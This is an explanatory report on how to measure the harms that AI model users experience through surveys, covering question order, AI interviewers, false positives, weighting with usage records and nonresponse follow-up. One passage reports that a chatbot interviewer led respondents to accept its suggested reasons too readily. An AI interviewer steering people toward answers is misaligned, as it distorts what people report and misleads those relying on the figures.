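Earlier questions change what people have in mind when they reach later ones. Austin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,243 paid participants to five versions of a survey about immigration and tariffs. In one version, people discussed each issue with an AI interviewer before answering a closed question about it. Their support for letting undocumented immigrants stay was 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of people who got the closed question first. The order made no difference on tariffs. The interview-first version also introduced the closed question by asking people to sum up their thoughts, so that wording may have contributed to the shift.

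In another version, the AI interview came after the closed question, which the researchers asked again later in the survey. The share of people who changed their answer was 13 percentage points higher on immigration, and 8 points higher on tariffs, than among people who had no follow-up. The interviewed people's answers also moved very slightly towards the extremes. A single fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", pushed immigration answers towards the extremes by almost the same amount, although that estimate could be due to chance. The effect may come more from having to explain an answer than from explaining it to an AI.

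A harm survey should ask the question used to calculate the published percentage before any conversation about the topic. A user who has spent ten minutes describing how the assistant comforts her after work may start to see dependence, or may persuade herself that she isn't dependent. Anthropic asked about hopes before fears in its 81,000 interviews and has no answers from before the conversation to show whether it changed what people reported. If a survey covers several harms, randomizing their order for each person at least prevents question order from always raising or lowering the reported rate of the same harm.

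Lists and open questions produce different errors. An open question ("Has the assistant affected your life for the worse?") counts only the harms that users remember and bother to type. Typing is more work on a phone, where people are more likely to talk to assistants about health and emotions. A list of harms reminds people of ones they had forgotten, so it usually gives higher figures, but it also makes it easy for people with nothing to report to answer "yes".

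Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* warns that agree-or-disagree statements suffer from acquiescence bias, the tendency to answer positively when confused or without an opinion. Nearly all the questions in OpenAI's pop-up survey used this format, so its agreement scores are probably somewhat too high. A question with two concrete options ("saw friends about as often as before" or "saw friends less often") avoids this bias.

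### Telling a person, a form or an AI

People tend to give more flattering answers to a human interviewer than on a form. ICMA, an association of local government managers, reports that when Pew compared telephone and web surveys, the share of people who said they were satisfied with their family life was 18 percentage points higher by telephone. This gap doesn't show which answers were true, because there is no record of family happiness to check them against.

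Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked recent university graduates about good and bad parts of their academic careers and checked the answers against the university's records. They randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form. Graduates admitted embarrassing facts more often on the web than to an interviewer, and their web answers were more accurate. Results for the automated telephone system fell in between.

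An AI interviewer is like a form in that no person is listening, but it replies like a person. *Social Presence in Web Surveys* (Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, 2001) described a disagreement, older than language models, about how people respond to computers with human-like features. Researchers in human-computer interaction held that human-like cues make people treat a computer as they would another person, which would bring the flattering answers back. Survey researchers had found that people were franker with computers about sensitive topics, even when the computer had a voice.

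Recent experiments haven't settled the matter. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The wording was the same for everyone, but the imagined questioner was a doctor in the room, a doctor on a chat screen or a chatbot.

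| Who asked | Participants | Average willingness to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, face to face | 98 | 4.78 |
| Doctor, by computer | 141 | 4.23 |
| Chatbot | 134 | 3.85 |

People were clearly less willing to confide in the chatbot than in the doctor in the room, but the difference between the chatbot and the doctor on the screen could be due to chance. Many participants in the on-screen doctor group seem to have doubted that the doctor was human. The group's average agreement that they had chatted with a machine was 5.12 out of 7, not far below the 5.92 in the chatbot group. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of talking through a screen than about the effect of talking to AI. The participants were also only imagining the scene and predicting what they would say, and patients have reasons to confide in a doctor that users don't have when they answer a survey.

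The label "AI" seems by itself to change how people respond. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students exchange personal questions and answers with a partner whose replies had been written in advance by either a person or a language model. When the researchers said that the partner was an AI, students wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it. Daily chatbot users may be less affected by the label, but an honest AI interviewer has to tell them that it is an AI.

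Other results are more encouraging. In the pilots that *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes, most people who answered a follow-up survey were at least as comfortable discussing money, crime and violence with an AI as with a human interviewer. But very few preferred the AI (none in one wave and six people in the next), and feeling comfortable doesn't necessarily make people answer candidly. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, notes that they may be useful for sensitive topics, because respondents might give a human interviewer more flattering answers.

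Most of this optimism is about AI interviewers replacing human ones. But an AI company would rarely hire people to interview its users, so its realistic alternative to an AI interviewer is a web form. None of these studies gives much reason to expect users to admit more to an AI than to a plain form. The case for an AI interviewer therefore has to rest on how much information it collects from people who are willing to talk.

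### What an AI interviewer gets out of people

Asking follow-up questions through a chatbot does get longer and more specific answers. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,800 members of an online panel to an ordinary survey or one of two chatbot versions, all covering national problems, the economy, news sources and jobs. One chatbot asked people to elaborate or rephrase. On the two opinion topics, this raised the share of answers that were specific, and the share that gave reasons, by 34 to 51 percentage points. The additional text mostly used the same words as other people's answers, so the chatbot may have brought out more detail about familiar themes without uncovering many new ones.

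The other chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the respondent whether it had understood correctly. When it proposed a reason for someone's view of the economy, 96% of respondents accepted it, but human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with only 67% of the reasons. The coders could have missed what some people meant. But they also put 10% to 40% of answers under "none of the above", depending on the question, while respondents chose that option less than 5% of the time, which suggests that respondents accepted the chatbot's categories too readily.

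This is a serious problem for a harm survey. Suppose the interviewer wrongly suggests to 3% of unharmed users that the assistant has made them lonelier, and two-thirds of them agree. Then 2% of unharmed users falsely report harm, and at the example assistant's rates they outnumber the users who were harmed. Barari and colleagues ran their survey in July 2024 with a model from the GPT-3 family. A current model would probably make fewer wrong suggestions, but users might agree just as readily with the ones it did make. Asking "What changed?" avoids the problem better than asking "So it made you lonelier, is that right?"

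AI interviewers are also consistent. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to human recruiters or AI voice agents, and found that the AI's interviews were more structured and collected more information relevant to hiring. In a survey, consistency removes the variation between interviewers, but it can also repeat the same error in every interview. With 200 human interviewers, some of the errors caused by their different habits cancel out. If a single model tends to steer people towards talk of dependence, more interviews won't reduce the error.

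How the company turns the transcripts into numbers also affects the result. Austin and colleagues had a language model summarise the reasons people gave for their views and say how common each was. In one summary, the model rated family and humanitarian concerns as highly prevalent and the absence of a criminal record as moderately prevalent. When a model labelled the comments individually, the first reason appeared in 13.5% of them and the second in 48.6%. The researchers checked 300 of the individual labels and found clear errors in only 4. A company should therefore have its model label each interview separately, then count the labels, and never ask the model to estimate how common a harm is.

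### Separating the mode from the people who choose it

If an AI interview finds more harm than a pop-up form, it may have drawn out harms that the form missed, or it may have attracted people with more to tell. A company can't tell which if it lets users choose the format. To separate the two explanations, it can invite people to "a survey about your experience with the assistant" and, after they agree, randomly assign them to the form or the interview, so that both groups contain a similar mix of people.

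Suppose 2% of people who choose a form report a harm, compared with 5% of those who choose an interview. When people are assigned to one or the other at random, the figures are 2.5% and 3.5%. The way of asking then accounts for about 1 point of the original 3-point gap, and differences between the people who choose each one account for the rest. This assumes that the interview affects people who prefer forms and people who prefer interviews equally.

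To have an 80% chance of detecting that the interview raises reports from 1.5% to 3%, the experiment needs about 1,500 people in each group. At a response rate of 3%, the company would have to invite about 100,000 accounts to fill both groups.

People can still leave after they are assigned to a mode, and a longer mode gives them more time to do so. In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, 43 people (about 7% of those who started) dropped out of the ordinary survey and 88 (about 13%) dropped out of one of the chatbot versions. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) compared voice, chat and a free choice between them among 571 people, and completion also varied with the mode. Only 10 of the 2,253 people who started the survey by Austin and colleagues left, all before the interview began, but they were being paid $3. Unpaid users who expected a quick pop-up will probably be less patient.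 If both versions ask about the harm near the start, most of those who leave will already have answered.

Randomly assigning people to two survey modes shows how much the answers differ, but not which mode is more accurate. Researchers often assume that the mode with more admissions of embarrassing facts is more accurate, and the graduates' records supported that. The assumption fails when a mode also produces false admissions, which can happen when people agree too easily with a chatbot. A company could test which mode is more accurate by including a mildly embarrassing question whose answer it can check, such as whether the user talked to the assistant after midnight in the past week.

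### How a few false reports swamp a rare harm

Two rates describe how well a question works. Its sensitivity is the share of harmed people who report the harm, and its false positive rate is the share of unharmed people who report it anyway. If everyone answers,

observed prevalence = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × false positive rate

Suppose 80% of the example assistant's harmed users report the harm, and 2% of its unharmed users also report one because they misread the question, were in a bad mood or clicked the wrong button. The survey estimate would be 0.015 × 0.8 + 0.985 × 0.02, or 3.2%, more than twice the true rate of 1.5%. In a sample of 1,000 people, there would be 12 true reports and about 20 false ones, so about 62% of the people who reported a harm wouldn't have had one. Another 3 people would have been harmed but not reported it.

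| False positive rate | Published rate, when the truth is 1.5% | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 45% |
| 2% | 3.2% | 62% |
| 5% | 6.1% | 80% |

In this example, a fifth of harmed users hide the harm out of shame, which is often what companies worry about most. A false positive rate of just 0.3% offsets that underreporting, and a higher one makes the published harm rate too high.

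False reports also make differences between groups and changes over time look smaller. With the same error rates, 2.8% of light users and 6.7% of heavy users would report harm, a ratio of about two and a half when the true ratio is six. If the company then halved the true rate by fixing the product, the published rate would fall only from 3.2% to 2.6%, and the product team might conclude that its work had achieved little.

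Free-text answers are affected too. If a researcher reads the 32 reports from those 1,000 people to learn what the harm is like, most of the reports will be about something else.

A second question can remove many false reports. Suppose everyone who says yes has to describe what happened, and a reader keeps 90% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones. Sensitivity falls to 72% and the false positive rate to 0.4%. The published rate is then 1.5%, with 27% of the remaining reports false. This matches the true rate partly by luck, because the harmed people the survey misses happen to balance the false reports it keeps, but the reports are much more useful.

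### Correcting for false reports

If a company knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for the true prevalence. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, and they use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true prevalence = (observed prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the example, that is (0.0317 − 0.02) ÷ (0.8 − 0.02), which gives back 1.5%.

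The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the company assumes a false positive rate of 1% when it is really 2%, it will estimate that 2.7% of users were harmed. If it assumes 3%, the estimate falls to 0.2%, and at 3.5% it becomes negative. A wrong guess about sensitivity changes the estimate much less. Assuming 60% gives 2.0%, and assuming 95% gives 1.3%. For a rare harm, the company should therefore focus on measuring the false positive rate accurately.

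The correction also widens the margin of error, even when the error rates are known exactly. With 600 answers, the corrected figure would be 1.5% plus or minus 1.8 points, which is consistent with nobody having been harmed.

Measuring the false positive rate is hard because the company needs people it knows to be unharmed. It could interview a random group of respondents at length and treat the interviewer's verdict as the truth, but it would need about 3,000 unharmed people to measure a rate of 2% to within half a point. An easier method is to ask about something that can't have happened, such as using a feature that doesn't exist. If 1% of people say they used it, roughly 1% are answering carelessly. This method misses people who read the harm question carefully but misunderstood it, so the true false positive rate may well be higher.

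People who are exhausted, drunk or in distress may fail a check for careless answers, and they may also be more likely to have been harmed. Deleting everyone who fails could therefore understate the harm rate, so the company should report the rate with and without them.

### Bogus answers in paid surveys

In February 2022, Pew asked people in an opt-in survey whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Among adults under 30, 12% said yes. So did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of everyone else. The true share rounds to zero. Pew calls these people "bogus respondents", who want to collect the reward with as little effort as possible. Some may claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions, though Pew says the reasons are hard to determine.

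Such answers can produce alarming headlines. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts a December 2023 poll by *The Economist* and YouGov in which 20% of young Americans said the Holocaust was a myth. In January 2024, Pew asked an identically worded question of 5,140 adults in a panel that it recruits by post from a random sample of addresses, and 3% of those under 30 agreed. The two groups differed in more ways than carelessness, so bogus answers may not explain the whole 17-point gap. But they could. If 3% is the true rate and everyone who holds the view reports it, the equation gives a result of 20% when the false positive rate is 17.5%.

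AI harm studies that recruit paid volunteers face the same risk. If 12% of the people in such a study said yes to everything, a harm with a true rate of 1.5% would appear to have a rate of about 13%. Well-run platforms have fewer people who answer this way, but researchers still have to show that this was true of the platform they used.

### Answers written by AI

A newer worry is that AI agents are filling in surveys. The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in *PNAS* in 2025 that this was technically possible, but there is little evidence so far that it happens often. Andrew Gordon of the crowdwork site Prolific led a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey firms. Fewer than 1% contained text that a human probably hadn't written, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The exception was Amazon Mechanical Turk, where about 16%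 of 400 responses contained such text.

Even those responses mostly looked like they came from old scripted bots, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. The three AI chatbots that Gordon's team tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, so attention checks would not catch answers from a capable model.

Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, and Westwood objected that outsiders can't test it. In its trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With so few human responses, its real false positive rate could be as high as 2.4%, so the responses it flagged at the 12 firms could all be human. The detector might also miss an agent built to evade it, since the trial used only five AI systems.

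Other studies report much higher numbers, partly because they count something else. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use a chatbot to help write their answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a survey panel with no human involved. Using a chatbot to help write answers is fairly common. In a survey of around 800 Prolific participants described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a quarter sometimes used AI to help with open-ended answers, and fewer than 10% did so very often. Researchers at a Max Planck Institute found that nearly half of their respondents had pasted in answers, according to CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms*, although some people paste from their own notes.

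*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tested seven platforms and found large differences between them, so a low rate of AI responses on one is weak evidence of a low rate on another. Human respondents remain a problem too. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* criticises a study for assuming that everyone who failed an attention check was a bot. All these figures will soon be out of date as agents become cheaper and more capable.

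### What carries over to signed-in users

Most of this evidence comes from people who were paid to answer. Users who see a pop-up inside an assistant usually aren't paid, so they earn nothing by inventing answers, and they have no screening question to get past. Rothschild and colleagues, two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, argue that a fake participant on a good platform has to build up a credible account history. An AI company can similarly see whether an account has months of ordinary use. Pew's 12% is therefore far too high an estimate for an in-product survey.

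Unpaid respondents also give careless answers. They click whatever closes the box, misread a question on a small screen or answer as a joke. A banner that is easy to close lets uninterested users leave without answering, whereas a pop-up that blocks the page until they respond leads some of them to answer at random. When the true rate is 1.5%, very few random answers are enough to distort the estimate badly, so a company may get a more accurate result from a banner even if fewer people respond.

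AI-written answers are a smaller concern. An agent working in a user's logged-in browser could complete the survey on the user's behalf, and the company would record the response as coming from a real account with a long history. The company should exclude any automated sessions it can detect. A user might also ask the assistant to help describe what went wrong. This isn't fraud, and it may help people who write poorly or in a second language, but the assistant would be helping to write a complaint about itself.

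When a company offers money for a longer interview or a follow-up study, people again have a motive to invent answers. The company can reduce this problem by inviting particular accounts instead of posting an open link, and by paying every participant the same amount whether or not they report a harm.

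## Weighting the answers with usage records

Even if every answer is honest and careful, the people who answer may use the assistant far more than most users do. Telephone pollsters have the same problem, but they know little more than a phone number about each person who hung up. An AI company that invites 100,000 accounts has usage records for all of them, including those that never answered. It can use records of how often, at what hours and on which device people use the assistant to count some answers more heavily than others, so that the respondents resemble everyone it invited.

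### From 2.8% back to 1.5%

Suppose the company behind the example assistant invites 100,000 users at random. Light users answer at a rate of 2% and heavy users at 10%, whether or not they have experienced the harm.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Answered | 1,800 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| Reported the harm | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| Weight of each answer | 50 | 10 | |
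| Harmed people after weighting | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |

The raw figure of 78 out of 2,800, or 2.8%, is too high because heavy users make up more than a third of the respondents but only a tenth of the people invited. To correct it, the company divides the number invited in each group by the number who answered. Each light user's answer then stands for 50 people and each heavy user's for 10, and the estimate returns to 1.5%.

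Statisticians call this post-stratification when the group sizes come from the whole population, here the company's full user base. The company could also take them from the invited sample, as the table does. The two versions agree in this example, but a real draw of 100,000 accounts might contain 10,150 heavy users by chance, and using counts from the full user base corrects for this.

Unequal weights usually cost some precision, because the estimate leans on fewer people. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a rule of thumb for the loss:

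effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

Here the effective sample size is 100,000² ÷ (1,800 × 50² + 1,000 × 10²), or about 2,170. By this rule, the 2,800 weighted answers are about as informative as 2,170 unweighted answers from a simple random sample. This small loss of precision is worth accepting to remove an error of 1.3 percentage points.

### When there are too many groups

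The company will probably want to weight by more than amount of use. Two levels of use, four of account age, three subscription plans, two devices and four times of day make 192 groups, with fewer than 15 answers each on average. Some groups would have no answers to weight.

Raking avoids this problem by matching one characteristic at a time. Suppose 30,000 of the invited accounts are new and 70,000 are old, but only 400 of the 2,800 respondents have new accounts (300 light users and 100 heavy ones). The company first weights by use, as before, so the respondents represent 16,000 new accounts and 84,000 old ones. It then multiplies the weights of new accounts by 30/16 and those of old accounts by 70/84. Account age now matches, but heavy users represent 9,375 accounts instead of 10,000, so the company adjusts for use again. Respondents with new accounts then represent 29,931 accounts instead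 of 30,000, and another round or two removes the remaining difference.

Pollsters often rake because a census gives them only the totals for each characteristic. An AI company knows how many users have each combination of characteristics, so it needs raking only for groups with few respondents. Raking will still leave some combinations under-represented, such as new users who are also heavy users, if they ignore the survey more than their newness and heavy use would separately suggest.

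Inverse-propensity weighting uses a model instead of groups. The company fits the model, usually a logistic regression, to the records to estimate each of the 100,000 people's chance of answering. Each respondent then counts as 1 divided by that chance, so someone with a 4% chance counts as 25 people. The correction for session-triggered prompts used the same arithmetic, but the software's settings determined those chances, whereas here the company has to estimate them.

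The main practical danger is that a very small predicted chance of responding produces a very large weight. A respondent with a predicted chance of 0.1% counts as 1,000 people, so in a population of 100,000, that person reporting a harm raises the estimate by one percentage point. Analysts usually cap such weights, which makes the estimate steadier but leaves some bias, or they group people by predicted chance and weight the groups.

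Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, which predicts from the records who has the harm. The company trains it on the respondents and applies it to everyone invited:

estimate = average predicted harm among everyone invited + weighted average of (actual − predicted harm) among respondents

The second term uses the response model's weights to correct the harm model's mistakes. Suppose the harm model wrongly predicts 2.8% for everybody. The first term is then 2.8%, the second is 1.5 − 2.8, or −1.3 points, and the total is 1.5%. Now suppose the response model wrongly gives everybody the same weight, but the harm model correctly predicts 1% for light users and 6% for heavy ones. The first term is then 1.5%, the second is zero, and the total is again 1.5%. The estimate can be wrong if both models are wrong, but it is right as long as one of them is. This matters because the response models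 that analysts assume are misspecified in practice, as Flores Cervantes and Brick (2016) note in *Nonresponse adjustments with misspecified models in stratified designs*.

### When harm itself changes who answers

All four methods rely on the missing-at-random assumption, which means that among people with similar usage records, whether someone answers is unrelated to whether they were harmed. The analysis of the two-week AI deactivation trial also relied on this assumption. The example was built to meet it, since harmed and unharmed heavy users both answered at 10%.

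If harmed people in each group answer at twice the rate of unharmed people, 36 harmed light users and 120 harmed heavy users reply. The unweighted estimate is 5.4%. Weighting by use lowers it to 2.9%, which is still nearly double the true rate.

| Harmed people's chance of answering, compared with others in their group | Raw figure | Weighted by use | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
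| The same | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Twice | 5.4% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

In the top row, weighting makes the estimate less accurate. Before weighting, the surplus of heavy users pushed the figure up and nonresponse among ashamed users pushed it down, so the two errors nearly cancelled. Weighting removes only the first error. A company that sees its figure fall from 1.4% to 0.8% after weighting might easily assume the lower figure is more reliable.

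Better records may not help much. Suppose the company can also flag heavy late-night use, and half of harmed users and 5% of unharmed users have the flag. If harmed people answer at twice the rate of unharmed people, with or without the flag, weighting by use and the flag together gives 2.7%, only slightly better than 2.9%. The flag would correct the error if late-night use were what made people answer. But when the harm itself prompts the answer, weighting can remove the error only if the records separate harmed people from unharmed people almost perfectly, and a company with such records would hardly need the survey.

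Doubly robust estimation has the same problem. A harm model trained on these respondents would estimate rates of 2.0% for light users and 11.3% for heavy users, so the overall estimate would again be 2.9%. The error arises because respondents differ from nonrespondents with similar usage records, whereas double robustness protects only against a mistake in one of the method's two models.

### Which records are worth using

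Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, concluded that a weighting variable should above all predict the outcome, which in a harm survey is the harm. Predicting who answers is useful but secondary. Weighting on a variable reduces bias only if the variable is related to both. If it predicts only who answers, weighting on it makes the estimate noisier without reducing bias. Weighting on a variable that predicts only the harm doesn't reduce bias either, but it does make the estimate more precise. A company may be tempted to choose the variables that best predict who answers, because it can observe that for everyone.

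In their simulations, they drew 1,000 samples of 400 people for each of several situations. About half of the people answered, and the true average was 26.4. The typical errors below are root mean squared errors, which include both bias and chance.

| Weighting variable | Typical error, unweighted | Typical error, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly related to answering and to the outcome | 7.0 | 1.1 |
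| Weakly related to answering, strongly to the outcome | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Strongly related to answering, not to the outcome | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Kish's rule is misleading in the first two situations because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. In the 100,000-person example, where they are related, the rule gives a margin of error of 0.51 percentage points. The actual margin is about 0.44 points, slightly smaller than a simple random sample of 2,800 would give, partly because the survey happened to collect extra answers from heavy users, whose experiences vary most. The unweighted figure is biased and has a margin of 0.61 points, so weighting reduces both the bias and the margin of error in this example.

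The best weighting variables will differ by harm. Browser type may predict who notices a banner but probably has little to do with whether anyone got bad legal advice. Late-night use might be relevant to dependence but not to loss of skill at work. Survey organisations usually apply one set of weights to every question. Little and Vartivarian suggest weighting only the outcomes where this lowers the estimated error, though in their simulations that rule often failed to identify cases where weighting made the estimates worse.

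Weighting by amount of use, the obvious choice for an AI company, may work less well than it does for the example assistant. If harm is as weakly related to amount of use as wellbeing was in Anthropic's study of Claude users, weighting by sessions will correct little. A company should then try weighting by the kinds of conversation people have, such as the share about personal problems. It should use records from before the invitation, since the survey could change how people use the assistant afterwards.

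A company can partly test its weights. In *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys*, Lohr, Riddles and Morganstein take a variable known for everyone in the sample and compare its average in the whole sample with its average among the weighted respondents. Suppose 7% of everyone invited used the assistant after midnight, but 11% of the respondents did, even after weighting by use. If chance can't explain the gap, the weights don't correct for something connected with late-night use. The company has to leave the test variable out of the weights, because weighting on a variable forces the two averages to agree. Passing the test is only mildly reassuring, because weighted respondents can match everyone else on every recorded habit and still differ in how ashamed they are.

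### The Anthropic Economic Index Survey

The Anthropic Economic Index Survey, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, links answers to usage records, although it covers work rather than harm in general. Every month the company invites a new, small random sample of people whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old. They see a banner on Claude's website or in Cowork, its desktop app, or get an email if they use Claude only on mobile. Anthropic's AI interviewer then asks about their jobs, what has changed and what they expect.

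Anthropic published the first results in its June 2026 Economic Index report. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. One in ten thought they would likely lose their own job in that time. On loss of skill, the question closest to a harm, 68% said they learned more with AI and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. People who delegated most to Claude reported learning at about the same rate as everyone else. The report acknowledges that these are self-assessments and that skills could erode anyway.

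To connect the answers with behaviour, Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June. It dropped respondents with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people. The cutoff makes sense for describing how someone works, since two sessions provide very little information, but it would bias a harm survey. If light users' sessions fall at random around an average of four a month, about 63% of the example assistant's light users would have fewer than five in a given month. Removing them would raise the harm rate from 1.5% to about 2.2% even if everybody answered. The cutoff would also exclude anyone who replied in April and had quit by mid-May. A company can avoid this by keeping everyone in the headline figure and applying the cutoff only to analyses that need session details.

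Anthropic says that the survey disproportionately reaches people who use AI more, that some users may be more likely than others to complete it, and that it does not represent the general population. The main text of the report gives no response rate and mentions no survey weights, though a separate appendix covers further methods. Unless that appendix describes weights, the published percentages are simple shares of respondents. The Decoder's headline, however, presented one finding as being about half of "Claude users" rather than half of respondents.

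Anthropic is well placed to weight the answers because it has usage records for the people who ignored the invitation. It previously weighted the answers to its Public Record survey of 51,993 Americans, recruited through the polling firm YouGov, to make the results nationally representative.

### Programmers, managers and women

About 30% of the survey's respondents work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% are managers, compared with 7%. This makes it hard to treat "over a third" as a forecast about the workforce. If 60% of the computing group and 25% of everyone else expected AI to do most of their tasks, the figure for respondents would be 35.5%. Weighting the computing group to its 4% share of US workers would lower that figure to about 26%.

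Whether that is an error depends on the target population. If 30% of Claude's users work in computing, 30% of survey respondents should too, and weighting to the US workforce would make the sample less representative of Claude's users. Anthropic reports that the computing share of respondents is close to that group's share of Claude usage, which is somewhat reassuring, though usage is measured in sessions, not people. Managers are 23% of respondents but management tasks are only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers use Claude for many other tasks. The respondents also live in many countries, so US employment is a rough benchmark even for the workforce.

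When the goal is to describe the workforce, the correction can be very large. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) examines research that measures each occupation's exposure to AI from conversation logs rather than survey answers. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of US jobs but account for 0.7% of Claude conversations. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the logs to match US employment, the estimated link between AI exposure and employment shrank by 42% with Microsoft Copilot data and by 93% with Claude data, where they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

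They also note that reweighting corrects which occupations appear in the data, but the cooks who use Claude may do different tasks from other cooks, and no representative data exist to correct for that. The same problem probably affects the survey. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that only 5% of US workers think AI will be capable of four-fifths or more of their current work by 2030. Their question used a higher threshold and a later date than the June survey's, so the 5% isn't directly comparable with that survey's figure of over a third. Still, differences in occupation and wording seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. People who use Claude often and agree to be interviewed about it probably expect more from AI than colleagues in the same job.

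Women make up only 12% of the linked sample, and the usage records may not show whether that is close to their true share of regular Claude users or far too low. If the company doesn't collect gender, it can ask respondents but not the people who closed the banner. Weighting women up to half of the sample would still leave an effective sample of about 4,100 out of 9,700 by Kish's rule, but half is the wrong target if most Claude users are men. If 3% of women and 1% of men had experienced a particular harm, a sample with 12% women would give a rate of 1.2%, while the true rate in a user base with 30% women would be 1.6%. Anthropic found that women spend more active time in chat and hand over fewer whole tasks, so the rates of some harms plausibly differ by gender.

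### Does account age stand in for enthusiasm?

The survey's most hopeful finding is that people who use Claude in more automated ways, giving it whole tasks with little further input, are more optimistic about their pay, job security and other aspects of work. Anthropic says it can't entirely rule out enthusiasm as the cause, because people who love AI may both delegate more and expect better things from it. But it reports that the estimates barely change when it controls for how long people have used Claude.ai, which it treats as a proxy for enthusiasm because early adopters tend to be keen.

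That check is weaker than it sounds, because if account age is a poor measure of enthusiasm, controlling for it would barely change the estimate, whether or not enthusiasm is the real cause. Suppose enthusiasm explains the entire link, and that it correlates at 0.5 with automated use and 0.3 with account age. Controlling for account age would then reduce the estimated effect of automated use by only about 7%. Even if account age correlated with enthusiasm at 0.5, which seems generous, the reduction would be 20%.

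Account age is probably a poor measure of enthusiasm. Someone who moved to Claude last month after two years of daily ChatGPT use has a new account but plenty of enthusiasm, while an employee who signed up early because a manager insisted may have none. Account age also reflects skill. According to PPC Land's description of Anthropic's March 2026 report, people with at least six months on Claude succeed in their conversations more often than newer users, even after controlling for task, model, country and use case. Old accounts also leave out early adopters who were disappointed and quit.

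Enthusiasm can also affect who answers the survey, and controlling for it among respondents doesn't correct this. If pessimists answer mainly when they use Claude for back-and-forth help, the survey will exaggerate how optimistic automated users are compared with the rest. Asking respondents how they feel about AI would give Anthropic a better control than account age, but it still wouldn't know how the people who declined feel. To learn about them, it would have to change who takes part, for example by offering payment to a randomly chosen half of the people it invites.

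## Following up people who did not answer, and bounding what stays unknown

A company can learn about people who ignored its survey by asking a random sample of them again. Pursuing all of them would be far too expensive, but a sample is enough if nearly everyone in it answers.

### A second survey of the people who ignored the first

The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this two-phase method in 1946. The company first sends a cheap survey to a large sample. It then draws a random part of the people who did not answer, spends heavily to reach them, and combines the two groups by their true shares:

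estimate = share who answered at first × their harm rate + share who did not × harm rate in the follow-up

Suppose the company behind the example assistant invites 100,000 random users to a survey, and 6% of harmed people and 3% of unharmed people answer. It gets 3,045 answers, of which 90 report the harm, for an estimate of 3.0%. The company then picks 1,000 of the 96,955 nonrespondents at random, offers them $20 to answer one short question, and keeps contacting them until all have answered. Of these, 14 or 15 people (about 1.45%) report the harm. Weighting the two rates by each group's share of the invited users gives a combined estimate of 0.030 × 3.0% + 0.970 × 1.45%, or 1.5%.

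The combined estimate has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, slightly wider than the first survey's 0.6. But its range, 0.8% to 2.2%, contains the true rate, while the first survey's range, 2.4% to 3.6%, does not. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the follow-up, where each person represents 97 others and one more report of harm would raise the estimate by 0.1 points. Following up 4,000 people would halve the margin, but sending more banners would barely change it.

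The company has to choose the 1,000 people at random, because staff who can choose whom to follow up will tend to pick people who look easy to persuade. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* adds that without a random subsample, it is debatable whether the final respondents still count as a probability sample. Large surveys subsample nonrespondents mainly to save money. *Subsampling for Non-response Follow-up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey that limited telephone follow-up to a random part of the sample.

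*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) shows that a follow-up can reveal errors whose direction could not be predicted from the response rates. Researchers had mailed a questionnaire to about 100,000 nurses in California and 65,000 in Pennsylvania, and 27% and 39% had answered, respectively. They then sampled 1,300 nonrespondents, offered them money and a much shorter questionnaire, and got answers from 91%. In Pennsylvania, nonrespondents felt burned out more often than respondents (3.37 against 3.24 on a seven-point scale), so the first survey had understated burnout. In California, burnout did not differ between the two groups, but the first survey had overstated how often nurses felt "used up" at the end of the day.

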